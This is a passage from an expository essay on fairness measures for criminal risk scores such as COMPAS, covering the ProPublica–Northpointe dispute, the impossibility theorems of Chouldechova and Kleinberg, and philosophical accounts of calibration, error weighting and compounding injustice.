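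Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that counting only high scores made the disparity worse. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. The response also wrongly claims that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, when ProPublica's counts show the reverse. The reporters had relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending from a group's baseline, and white defendants had a lower baseline.

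So both sides were right about the main facts. Both counted a new arrest as reoffending, so any skew in whom police arrest affects every figure here.

### The measures

Let *Y* be 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not, let *F* be 1 if the system flags that person and 0 if not, and let *G* be the person's group. Then P(*F* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, *G*) is the share of people flagged among those in the group who do not reoffend. Each measure in the table requires one such share to be the same in every group. The last two columns give its value in ProPublica's data.

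| Measure | The share that must be equal | In symbols | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Of everyone, those flagged | P(*F* = 1 ∣ *G*) | 59% | 35% |
| Equal positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those flagged, those who reoffend | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *F* = 1, *G*) | 63% | 59% |
| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | Of those who do not reoffend, those flagged | P(*F* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 0, *G*) | 45% | 23% |
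| Equal false negative rates (FNR) | Of those who reoffend, those not flagged | P(*F* = 0 ∣ *Y* = 1, *G*) | 28% | 48% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, but that is a different quantity, 1 − PPV. By that definition, the rate would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which would reverse ProPublica's finding.

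Calibration applies to the score *S*, before anyone picks a cut-off. It requires P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *S* = *s*, *G*) = *s* for every score *s* and every group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they can meet only a weaker version, in which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS roughly met this version for Black and white defendants. Its false positive and false negative rates still differed by race at every cut-off.

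### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explained the pattern with a short piece of algebra. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend. The system catches all but the share it misses, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

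FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This holds for any method of flagging people, because it depends only on how many people in each group are flagged correctly or incorrectly.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the system has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the system correctly flags 350 of them. Those 350 make up 70% of its flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend, and the system correctly flags 140 of them and wrongly flags 60 others. But 800 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 7.5%.

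The system's owner could instead require equal error rates, with an FPR and an FNR of 30% in both groups. The system would then correctly flag 140 people in the second group and wrongly flag 240, so a flagged person in that group would have a 37% chance of reoffending, compared with 70% in the first group. Alternatively, the owner could keep the PPV at 70% and lower the first group's FPR to 7.5%, but the system would then miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders.

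In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had had its overall positive predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups, its false positive rates under the formula would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The different base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap of 16 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

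### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

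Suppose the base rate of reoffending is 50% in one group and 20% in another. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Balance requires people who do not reoffend to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who do reoffend to have the same average score, *y*, in both groups. The first group gives 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, and the second gives 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so a score can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who will reoffend and 0 to everyone else.

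If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would allow other solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy all three conditions, but it wouldn't distinguish between people. More informative scores might also satisfy them, but equal base rates don't guarantee it.

Chouldechova's formula has a slightly different exception, because the formula deals only with flags. If a system never flags anyone wrongly, its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Its false negative rates can also be equal across groups, even if it misses many reoffenders. Such a system would have to flag only people who are certain to reoffend, so few courts could find it useful.

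Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem covers human judgment as well. A judge who estimates risk without software can't escape it.

Equal selection rates also tend to conflict with the other measures. In the version of the example where all error rates are 30%, the system flags 500 people in the first group and 380 in the second. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that selection rates and error rates can both be equal across groups only when base rates match or the system flags people at random. Equal average scores conflict with calibration when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

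### How nearly the measures can agree

These theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a system unfair over a difference of half a percentage point. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that if small differences are tolerated, many models are acceptable by several measures at once. How small the tolerances can be depends on the base rates and the accuracy of the score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound. Suppose base rates differ by 12 points, as in Broward County, and a calibrated score is on average 0.4 away from the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). Then the average scores of people with the same outcome must differ between the groups by at least about 5 points out of 100, taking reoffenders and others together. Some courts might accept that, but the gap in flags can be much larger, as with the 16-point gap above.

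Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much unfairness of these kinds has to remain. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × *D*

Imbalance adds up the differences between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome. Miscalibration adds up the differences between groups in the reoffending rates of people with the same score. Both sums give more weight to outcomes and scores that are common and occur in both groups. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome. *D* is the first group's share of all reoffenders minus its share of everyone else. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

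In the example, 500 of the 700 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,300 others are in the first group, so *D* is about 0.33. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate, 0.5 or 0.2, is calibrated in both groups. Its mean squared error is 0.205, so the budget is 0.068. All of this is imbalance, because people in the first group score 0.3 higher whether or not they reoffend. Giving everyone 0.35 instead removes the imbalance, but the same score then corresponds to a 50% risk in the first group and a 20% risk in the second. The mean squared error rises to 0.2275 and the budget to 0.075, all of it miscalibration.

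Any loss of accuracy increases the total in this way. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in experiments on the COMPAS data, where methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. Better prediction therefore helps everyone in the dispute, so fairness and accuracy do not always compete. The word "budget" may suggest too much, though, because unfairness against one group can cancel unfairness against the other in the total, and someone who cares mainly about wrongly detained people has no reason to accept the weights. The link with accuracy also weakens for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as income, where a score can sometimes be both calibrated and balanced without being perfect.

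Another way to ease the conflict is to apply one measure to the scores and another to the decisions based on them. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated score can balance only one kind of error across groups. But *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who identified when calibrated scores can lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's formula because those decisions will have unequal predictive values. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead derives decisions with equal predictive values but unequal error rates.

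*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to the rule used to judge them, some rules can give groups equal predictive value and equal error rates at once. Chouldechova's formula implies that a rule that still makes some false accusations can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. That would be a real solution, but it depends on how much people change their behavior in response to the rule, which is hard to know before trying it.

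### Whether fairness itself is in conflict

Commentators often call these results "the impossibility of fairness". Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, reply that only the perfect balance of three group statistics is impossible, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry that the label lets people avoid moral argument by treating every system as equally defensible because none can be perfect. COMPAS misclassified more than a third of all defendants, which would be a serious complaint even if the mistakes fell evenly across groups. Group comparisons also can't show whether such predictions should influence a sentence at all. Green (2021) later proposed judging algorithms by whether they promote justice in practice, and argued that this offers an escape from the impossibility.

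Their logical point is correct. The theorems imply a conflict within fairness only if fairness requires at least two of the incompatible measures. Someone who thinks fairness requires calibration alone can regard unequal false positive rates as a regrettable side effect, and someone who thinks no statistic captures fairness faces no dilemma. But many people find both complaints about COMPAS convincing, and for them the conflict is real. Looking at the wider context may change which measure they favour, or persuade them to stop using the score, but a court that keeps the score still can't equalise all the measures.

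Whoever runs such a system therefore has to choose between fairness measures, and a court that adopts a vendor's score and cut-offs without discussion has accepted a choice too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the measure to the use: equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. These suggestions are plausible, but they rest on views about what patients and defendants are owed. For the two groups of 1,000, the algebra shows that the choice is between more wrongful flags in one group, a flag that means less in the other, and hundreds of missed reoffenders, but it can't determine which of these is fair.

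## Two views of equal treatment: equal meaning and equal weighing of errors

Philosophers have tried to make that choice by asking what equal treatment means. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help much because each side in the COMPAS dispute can claim it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. On one view, a given score should provide the same evidence about a person, whatever their group. On the other, whoever acts on the score should treat a mistake as equally serious whichever group it affects. The second view doesn't require equal error rates, because a court can weigh errors equally and still make them at different rates for different groups.

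### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven measures and argues that fairness can require at most one of them, calibration. If fairness requires a measure to be equal across groups, it must be equal for every perfectly fair predictor, so a single perfectly fair predictor for which it differs is enough to rule it out as a requirement. Predictions about crime or debt are too contested to provide such an example, so he uses coins.

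In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads when the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and relies on the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do better. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, the kind of unfairness he has in mind.

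Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, ten of the twenty people in each room get heads.

| Measure (a flag is a prediction of heads) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
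| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated, but every measure in the table differs between the rooms, as do the other measures on Hedden's list. The rooms have equal base rates, so these differences don't come from the unequal base rates described in the impossibility theorems. They arise because most people in room A are fairly clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to even odds, where any predictor makes more mistakes.

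The example counts against Northpointe's view as well as ProPublica's. A flag is right 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other, so fairness doesn't require equal positive predictive value either. The only criterion the example doesn't rule out is calibration of the finer score.

Hedden also gives a positive argument for the measure, since surviving one test is only a weak reason to accept it. If a score of 0.8 corresponded to an 80% risk in one group and a 60% risk in another, the same score would be different evidence depending on the person's group. Anyone interpreting it correctly would have to take group membership into account, which to Hedden seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

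Hedden doesn't think calibration is sufficient for fairness. He thinks fairness may also require a system to ignore group membership, and the two requirements can conflict. If the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance, the only calibrated method is to score people by their room. Hedden leans towards keeping calibration and allowing the use of group membership. Many people would resist that choice if the rooms were racial groups.

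*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that fairness doesn't require calibration either, since people don't demand it in ordinary hiring. But the comparison could also show that ordinary hiring is less fair than people assume.

### Base rate tracking

COMPAS met only the weaker version of calibration, which doesn't require a score to equal the actual risk. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that this version is not enough for fairness. In his view, a fair score must also satisfy "base rate tracking", which requires any difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates.

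A score can satisfy the weaker version and still greatly exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose that 30% of people with a score of 0.1 reoffend and 35% of people with a score of 0.9 do, whichever group they belong to. If nine-tenths of the first group score 0.1 and nine-tenths of the second score 0.9, with everyone else getting the other score, the average scores are 0.18 and 0.82, while the base rates are 30.5% and 34.5%. A judge who reads the scores as probabilities will see a gap of 64 percentage points instead of 4, and will think the second group far more dangerous.

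*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking, though strictly weaker than full calibration, is also incompatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Relaxing the equal-meaning view from full calibration to base rate tracking therefore doesn't reconcile it with ProPublica's measure.

Eva thinks full calibration is too strict a requirement. His example is an algorithm that rates drivers by their credit history alone. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5%, and drivers with bad credit get 10%. Among old drivers, the true risks are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the risk is 3.75% whatever their credit. If the four groups are the same size, old and young drivers have the same average score and the same base rate, so the algorithm tracks base rates. It isn't calibrated by age, because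 old drivers have a lower true risk than young drivers at a score of 5% and a higher one at a score of 10%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these differences offset each other.

That is little comfort to a careful old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young one. A young driver with bad credit can also complain, since credit history has nothing to do with risk among the young. Base rate tracking seems better as a check for inflated gaps between groups than as a full account of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions Eva's claim that different risks must lead to different scores. Airport staff screen everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and many people think the uniform treatment is what makes the screening fair.

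### One person, many groups

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score may be calibrated for some of them but not for others.

In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to both Emily, a white woman of 20, and Jamal, a Black man of 35. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of each racial group and 80% of each age group, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But 92.5% of the men who score 8 have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Emily's risk is 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three together.

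Statisticians call this the reference class problem, which dates back to John Venn in the nineteenth century. A person's probability depends on the group used to calculate it, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right group. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if her racial group is the right one, and nobody has argued that it is. Some computer scientists now calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once. Hu grants that this may make predictions more accurate, but thinks it can't guarantee equal meaning unless the groups include the right one for every person. Anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need calibration.

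Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because the people any other predictor got wrong can be made into a group. This is a weaker objection than it seems, since nobody could identify that group in advance. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, that probability is correct for any group of tosses chosen beforehand. Emily's case is a stronger objection, because her age and sex are known from the start and change the estimate.

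A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that a randomly chosen Black person and a randomly chosen white person with the same score have the same expected risk. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to the individuals scored, but it still has some value. If a score overstates the risk of Black defendants by 20 points and judges take it at face value, they will detain too many of them, and calibration by race prevents that error. Hu leaves room for defences of this kind, and her objection applies equally to base rate tracking and to other group measures used to show fairness to individuals.

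### When the rooms are races

Hedden admits that rooms are very different from races. Room B has no history of oppression, and sitting in it doesn't affect how a coin lands. But he replies that one fair case that violates a measure is enough to show that the measure isn't a condition of fairness. The argument doesn't depend on coins either. If researchers took any calibrated predictor of reoffending and randomly assigned the people it scored to two rooms, the error rates might differ even though nobody had suffered for being in a particular room.

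This argument works against anyone who claims that fairness demands equal error rates in every conceivable case, but critics of COMPAS don't need such a strong claim. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If so, fairness might require a measure to be equal across races even if it doesn't require this across the rooms in Hedden's example.

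One reason to distinguish them is that people can be hard to predict for different reasons. The people in room B were hard to predict because they happened to get coins with near-even odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor applicant who would reliably repay a loan has difficulty showing it. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness". A high rate of wrongful refusals may indicate that many people in a group are in this position. A bank that has avoided a neighbourhood may be partly responsible for knowing little about it, whereas nobody is to blame for how the coins were distributed.

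### How the cost of errors fixes a cut-off

The second view starts with what happens after the prediction. A court has to decide whether to detain someone whose risk of reoffending is *p*. Let *c*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of detaining a person who would not have reoffended, and *c*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of releasing one who does, counting moral costs as well as money. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>FP</sub>, and release has an expected cost of *pc*<sub>FN</sub>. Detention is the less costly choice when

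*p* > *c*<sub>FP</sub>/(*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>)

A court that considers a wrongful detention nine times as bad as a wrongful release should therefore detain only people whose risk is above 0.9. If it considers the two equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. The bank's cut-off for lending comes from the same formula.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives a more general version that also gives values to correct decisions. The weight of each error is then the difference in value between deciding rightly and deciding wrongly about that kind of person. He warns that real courts face complications that a weighted sum of errors may not capture. Needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and it also affects families and neighbourhoods. But any court that detains people by score must set a threshold, which reflects how it weighs the two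 mistakes.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) uses the same reasoning to separate belief from action. In one example, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. She should vote to acquit in a criminal trial, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. If Bill sues John, she should find John liable, because the two errors are then about equally bad. In another example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby found near a bat. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal if untreated. If missing a case is 100,000 times as bad as giving needless shots, the formula puts the cut-off for treatment at about a 0.001% chance of rabies.

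Hellman thinks calibration and predictive value are poorly suited to measuring fairness because they concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. For example, if an exam reflects women's knowledge more accurately than men's, she thinks we need to know whether the errors raise or lower men's marks before we can tell whether it is unfair to men.

Long's work suggests that she separates the two too sharply. Suppose a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. At that score, a Black defendant has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The effect is the same as if the judge had openly set a lower cut-off for Black defendants. Long concludes that once the cut-offs are right, a fair procedure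 needs calibrated scores. He thus arrives at calibration, the measure Hedden favours, by considering the harm that errors do.

### Error ratios as a warning sign

To check whether courts weigh errors equally for each group, Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS seems to err towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants, like a legal system that required proof beyond reasonable doubt only for white defendants.

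Hellman says this appearance is misleading. The ratio covers everyone in a group, including people whose cases are clear, so it depends on who is in the group as well as on where the cut-off lies. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, a court applying its usual standard of proof would convict far fewer of them than of ordinary suspects, and its mix of errors would change too. In Hedden's rooms, too, everyone faces the same cut-off of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad, yet the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

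Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as its definition. When a group has a history of mistreatment, unequal ratios give officials an extra reason to spend money checking the data, for example for arrests that reflect policing more than crime. They are also a reason to ask whether an earlier injustice produced the difference in base rates. Hellman thinks the most promising remedy is better prediction. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a system that knows a defendant's race could use housing information only where it improves the prediction.

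The measure that ProPublica made famous can fairly be used as a reason to investigate, but it can't establish bias by itself. An unequal ratio may come from a biased cut-off or from one group having more clear cases, and an investigation can show which.

### Unequal rates and unequal costs

Long goes further and denies that equal false positive rates matter to fairness in themselves. He imagines a teacher with two sections of thirty students. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 in section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so 80% of her Bs are correct in both sections. But the share of students who deserve an A but get a B is 10% (2 of 20) in section 1 and 40% (4 of 10) in section 2.

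A student from section 2 who wrongly got a B might complain that being in that section put him at greater risk of a wrong grade. Long thinks this complaint is confused. The false positive rate is high in section 2 because the section has more weak papers and fewer strong ones, though the teacher marks both sections by the same standard. To make the rates equal, she would have to mark the sections by different standards, so papers equally likely to deserve a B could get different grades. The student's real complaint is that she misjudged his paper, and more accurate marking would address that.

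The argument is strong when the sections differ only in quality. It is weaker if the teacher finds good work harder to recognise in one section, perhaps because she knows less about its topics. A grade of B could still be right 80% of the time in both sections even though good students in one found it much harder to stand out, which is Grant's point.

Long allows different cut-offs when the same mistake does more harm to one group. He says there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is systematically worse for Black defendants and their communities. If a wrongful detention is 9 times as bad as a wrongful release for one group and 19 times as bad for another, the formula gives cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. This justification doesn't depend on base rates or false positive rates. Its weak point is that somebody has to estimate the harm to each group and defend treating two equally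 risky people differently.

The harm of an error also depends on whether a flag leads to jail or to an offer of services. If missing a person who needed help is four times as bad as giving a place to someone who didn't, the cut-off for offering services is a 0.2 probability of needing help.

Long gives a similar example to argue against requiring equal false positive rates. Suppose officials use COMPAS to decide who gets a cash payment meant for people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants who would not be rearrested would wrongly qualify about twice as often as white ones, so the inequality that ProPublica criticised would favour them. Making the rates equal would mean requiring a higher risk score from Black defendants, which few people would call fairer. Comparing false positive rates alone therefore can't show which group has grounds for complaint.

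### Equal care

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to people from another, not on the outcomes for the groups. Their account draws on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in labour markets and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent others for failing to show them the goodwill they are owed.

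In this account, a judge's cut-offs follow from their attitudes to error. A judge who considers a wrongful detention nine times as bad as a wrongful release for white defendants, but only three times as bad for Black defendants, will use a cut-off of 0.9 for white defendants and 0.75 for Black defendants. Black defendants would have good reason to resent that judge, even if the two groups happened to have the same false positive rate. They would have less reason to resent a judge who applied 0.9 to everyone but made more mistakes about Black defendants.

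Concern is hard to observe from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern, but the example of the two rooms shows how such evidence can mislead. A more direct check, which Hedden discusses, is to compare borderline cases. If the least risky white person a court detains has a 90% risk and the least risky Black person it detains has a 75% risk, the court is applying different cut-offs. Even this doesn't prove unequal concern, because equal concern may require different cut-offs when the same error harms some people more than others.

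The theory explains well why deliberate favouritism is wrong. It is less able to explain what is wrong with an official who cares little about everyone, because that concern, though slight, is still equal. But it can cover some cases in which nobody chose a biased cut-off. For example, a company that tests its product carefully on one group and never on another has arguably cared less about the second.

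### What people judge fair

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two groups, "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems on a seven-point scale. One was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

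Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, participants often considered the difference legitimate and rated the system that preserved it as fairer. This is odd in one respect, because the system with 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants may have been judging which result seemed honest or natural rather than which they would want.

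Beliefs about the cause of a gap also affected how readily people accepted it, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of this effect. According to the abstract, people accepted a gap more readily when it was consistent with imbalances in the training data. According to the introduction, they accepted it less readily when they attributed it to imbalanced data collection, and more readily when the task seemed harder for one group.

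The participants came from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, so they don't represent the public. The questions were about overall accuracy, so the answers can't show whether people would choose calibration over equal weighing of errors. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them, which is a reason to be cautious about any such poll. Still, the results fit the philosophers' doubts about simple parity, since people seemed to want to know why a gap existed before judging it.

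### The prediction or the decision

Hedden holds that a prediction can be perfectly fair even if people use it unfairly or for nefarious ends. One predictor may serve many purposes, or merely satisfy someone's curiosity. He answers the objection that a prediction nobody acts on can't be unfair by saying that beliefs may wrong people too. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin, who was African American, was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman mistook him for staff and handed him her coat check. Some philosophers think it would have been objectionable to believe he was staff because of statistics about race, even if she had kept the belief to herself.

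Hellman and Long think fairness mainly concerns what people do with a prediction. According to Long, people who call a predictive tool unfair often mean that the whole process of deciding with it may produce unfair outcomes.

The disagreement affects where each side looks for a remedy. Hedden compares prediction to a congestion charge, which cuts traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. He would keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. He would also keep an accurate score and change the cut-offs, the law or the social conditions behind the risks. He concedes that such changes may be politically impossible, or beyond the power of the company that builds the software. In some of those cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

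In practice, people who hold either view can often agree on using a calibrated score with cut-offs that reflect the harm errors do. They differ over what a software company can promise. If fairness is a property of the prediction, Northpointe could test COMPAS for it before knowing who would buy the score. But that test can't be enough if fairness depends on the decision, because the same false positive may lead to jail for one person and a housing service for another. COMPAS involves both prediction and decision, because Northpointe also sorted its scores into low, medium and high risk, and telling a judge which scores count as high is already part of the decision.

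## The view that predictions should not build on past injustice

A bank can use a calibrated score, weigh its mistakes equally for every group, and still refuse minority applicants far more often because past discrimination left them with less money. Some philosophers and lawyers think this is wrong even if every record is accurate, because the bank harms people a second time for an injustice they have already suffered. Others first ask whether the records show real differences between people.

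### What the records measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disputes about fair algorithms to assumptions that people make before any calculation. A college, for example, cares about qualities such as ability and persistence but sees only test scores and survey answers. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that these records reflect real differences between applicants, apart from small errors. Another, "we're all equal", is that every group has much the same range of ability, so a large gap between groups in the records must come from something else, such as test questions that work differently for different groups.

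Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 600. One group of applicants averages 600 and another averages 550, with the same spread. If the scores measure ability accurately, lowering the cutoff for the second group would favour weaker applicants over stronger ones. But if the groups are equally able, a 550 in the second group shows the same ability as a 600 in the first, and a college that uses a single cutoff rejects people as able as those it admits.

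Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of both claims. If the records are faithful, giving similar scores to people with similar records guarantees fairness. Yes-or-no decisions can't fully achieve this, because any cut-off separates some people with nearly identical scores, as a cut-off of 600 separates someone at 599 from someone at 600. If the groups are equal, giving them similar outcomes guarantees that the process doesn't discriminate between them. Each method can go wrong when the other method's assumption is true.

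The scores can't show which assumption is true. The recorded gap of 50 points is the real gap plus whatever the test adds, so 50 + 0, 20 + 30 and 0 + 50 would all produce the same records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes this point about reoffending, where anyone who judges a forecast has to assume something about the true rates because arrest records may be skewed. Other evidence can narrow the choice. The college could check whether students from the second group who scored 550 later earn the same grades as students from the first who scored 600, although the grades might be skewed too.

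*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these assumptions matter more than whether a fairness rule concerns individuals or groups. Calibration compares groups, but it takes recorded outcomes at face value, and so does a rule that treats individuals with the same records alike.

Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On that reading, the groups may differ, but only because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and the decision should ignore those differences. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but evidence could refute only the factual claim. Critics of the bank have to rely on the moral claim, because its minority applicants are in fact less likely to repay. Friedler and colleagues cite John Roemer's suggestion that the disagreement may be about how late in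 life society should still be compensating for unequal opportunities. For example, someone might want to make allowances for a bad school in college admissions but not in hiring surgeons.

### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason, which other reasons can outweigh, not to compound an injustice, even when their decisions rest on accurate data. In her account, someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim's situation worse. In her main example, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, and abused women are more likely to die while the policy runs. The abuse then costs her money as well.

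Hellman agrees that the insurer didn't abuse Amy and that the bank didn't cause the discrimination its applicants suffered, but she thinks both still bear some responsibility for what they add to the injustice. Another of her examples is Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because her school received an unjustly small share of public money. An employer that rejects her is less to blame than the state, but it chose its hiring criteria and knows that some applicants lack skills because of injustice.

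This is a good argument for hesitating, but it doesn't show how much an innocent party should pay. On the figures given earlier for the bank, lending to someone with a 0.85 chance of repaying loses £50 on average. Hellman recognises that an insurer that absorbed such costs alone would lose customers to its rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of 42 American states that had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. She also accepts that in hiring and lending the duty may help only people who fall just short of the standard.

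Using different data may not avoid the problem. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because racial discrimination by employers has lowered it. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may have affected all three, since low pay makes it harder to keep up with bills and to marry, and the stress of discrimination harms health. She thinks machine learning could find predictors less connected to past injustice, but only if its designers look for them.

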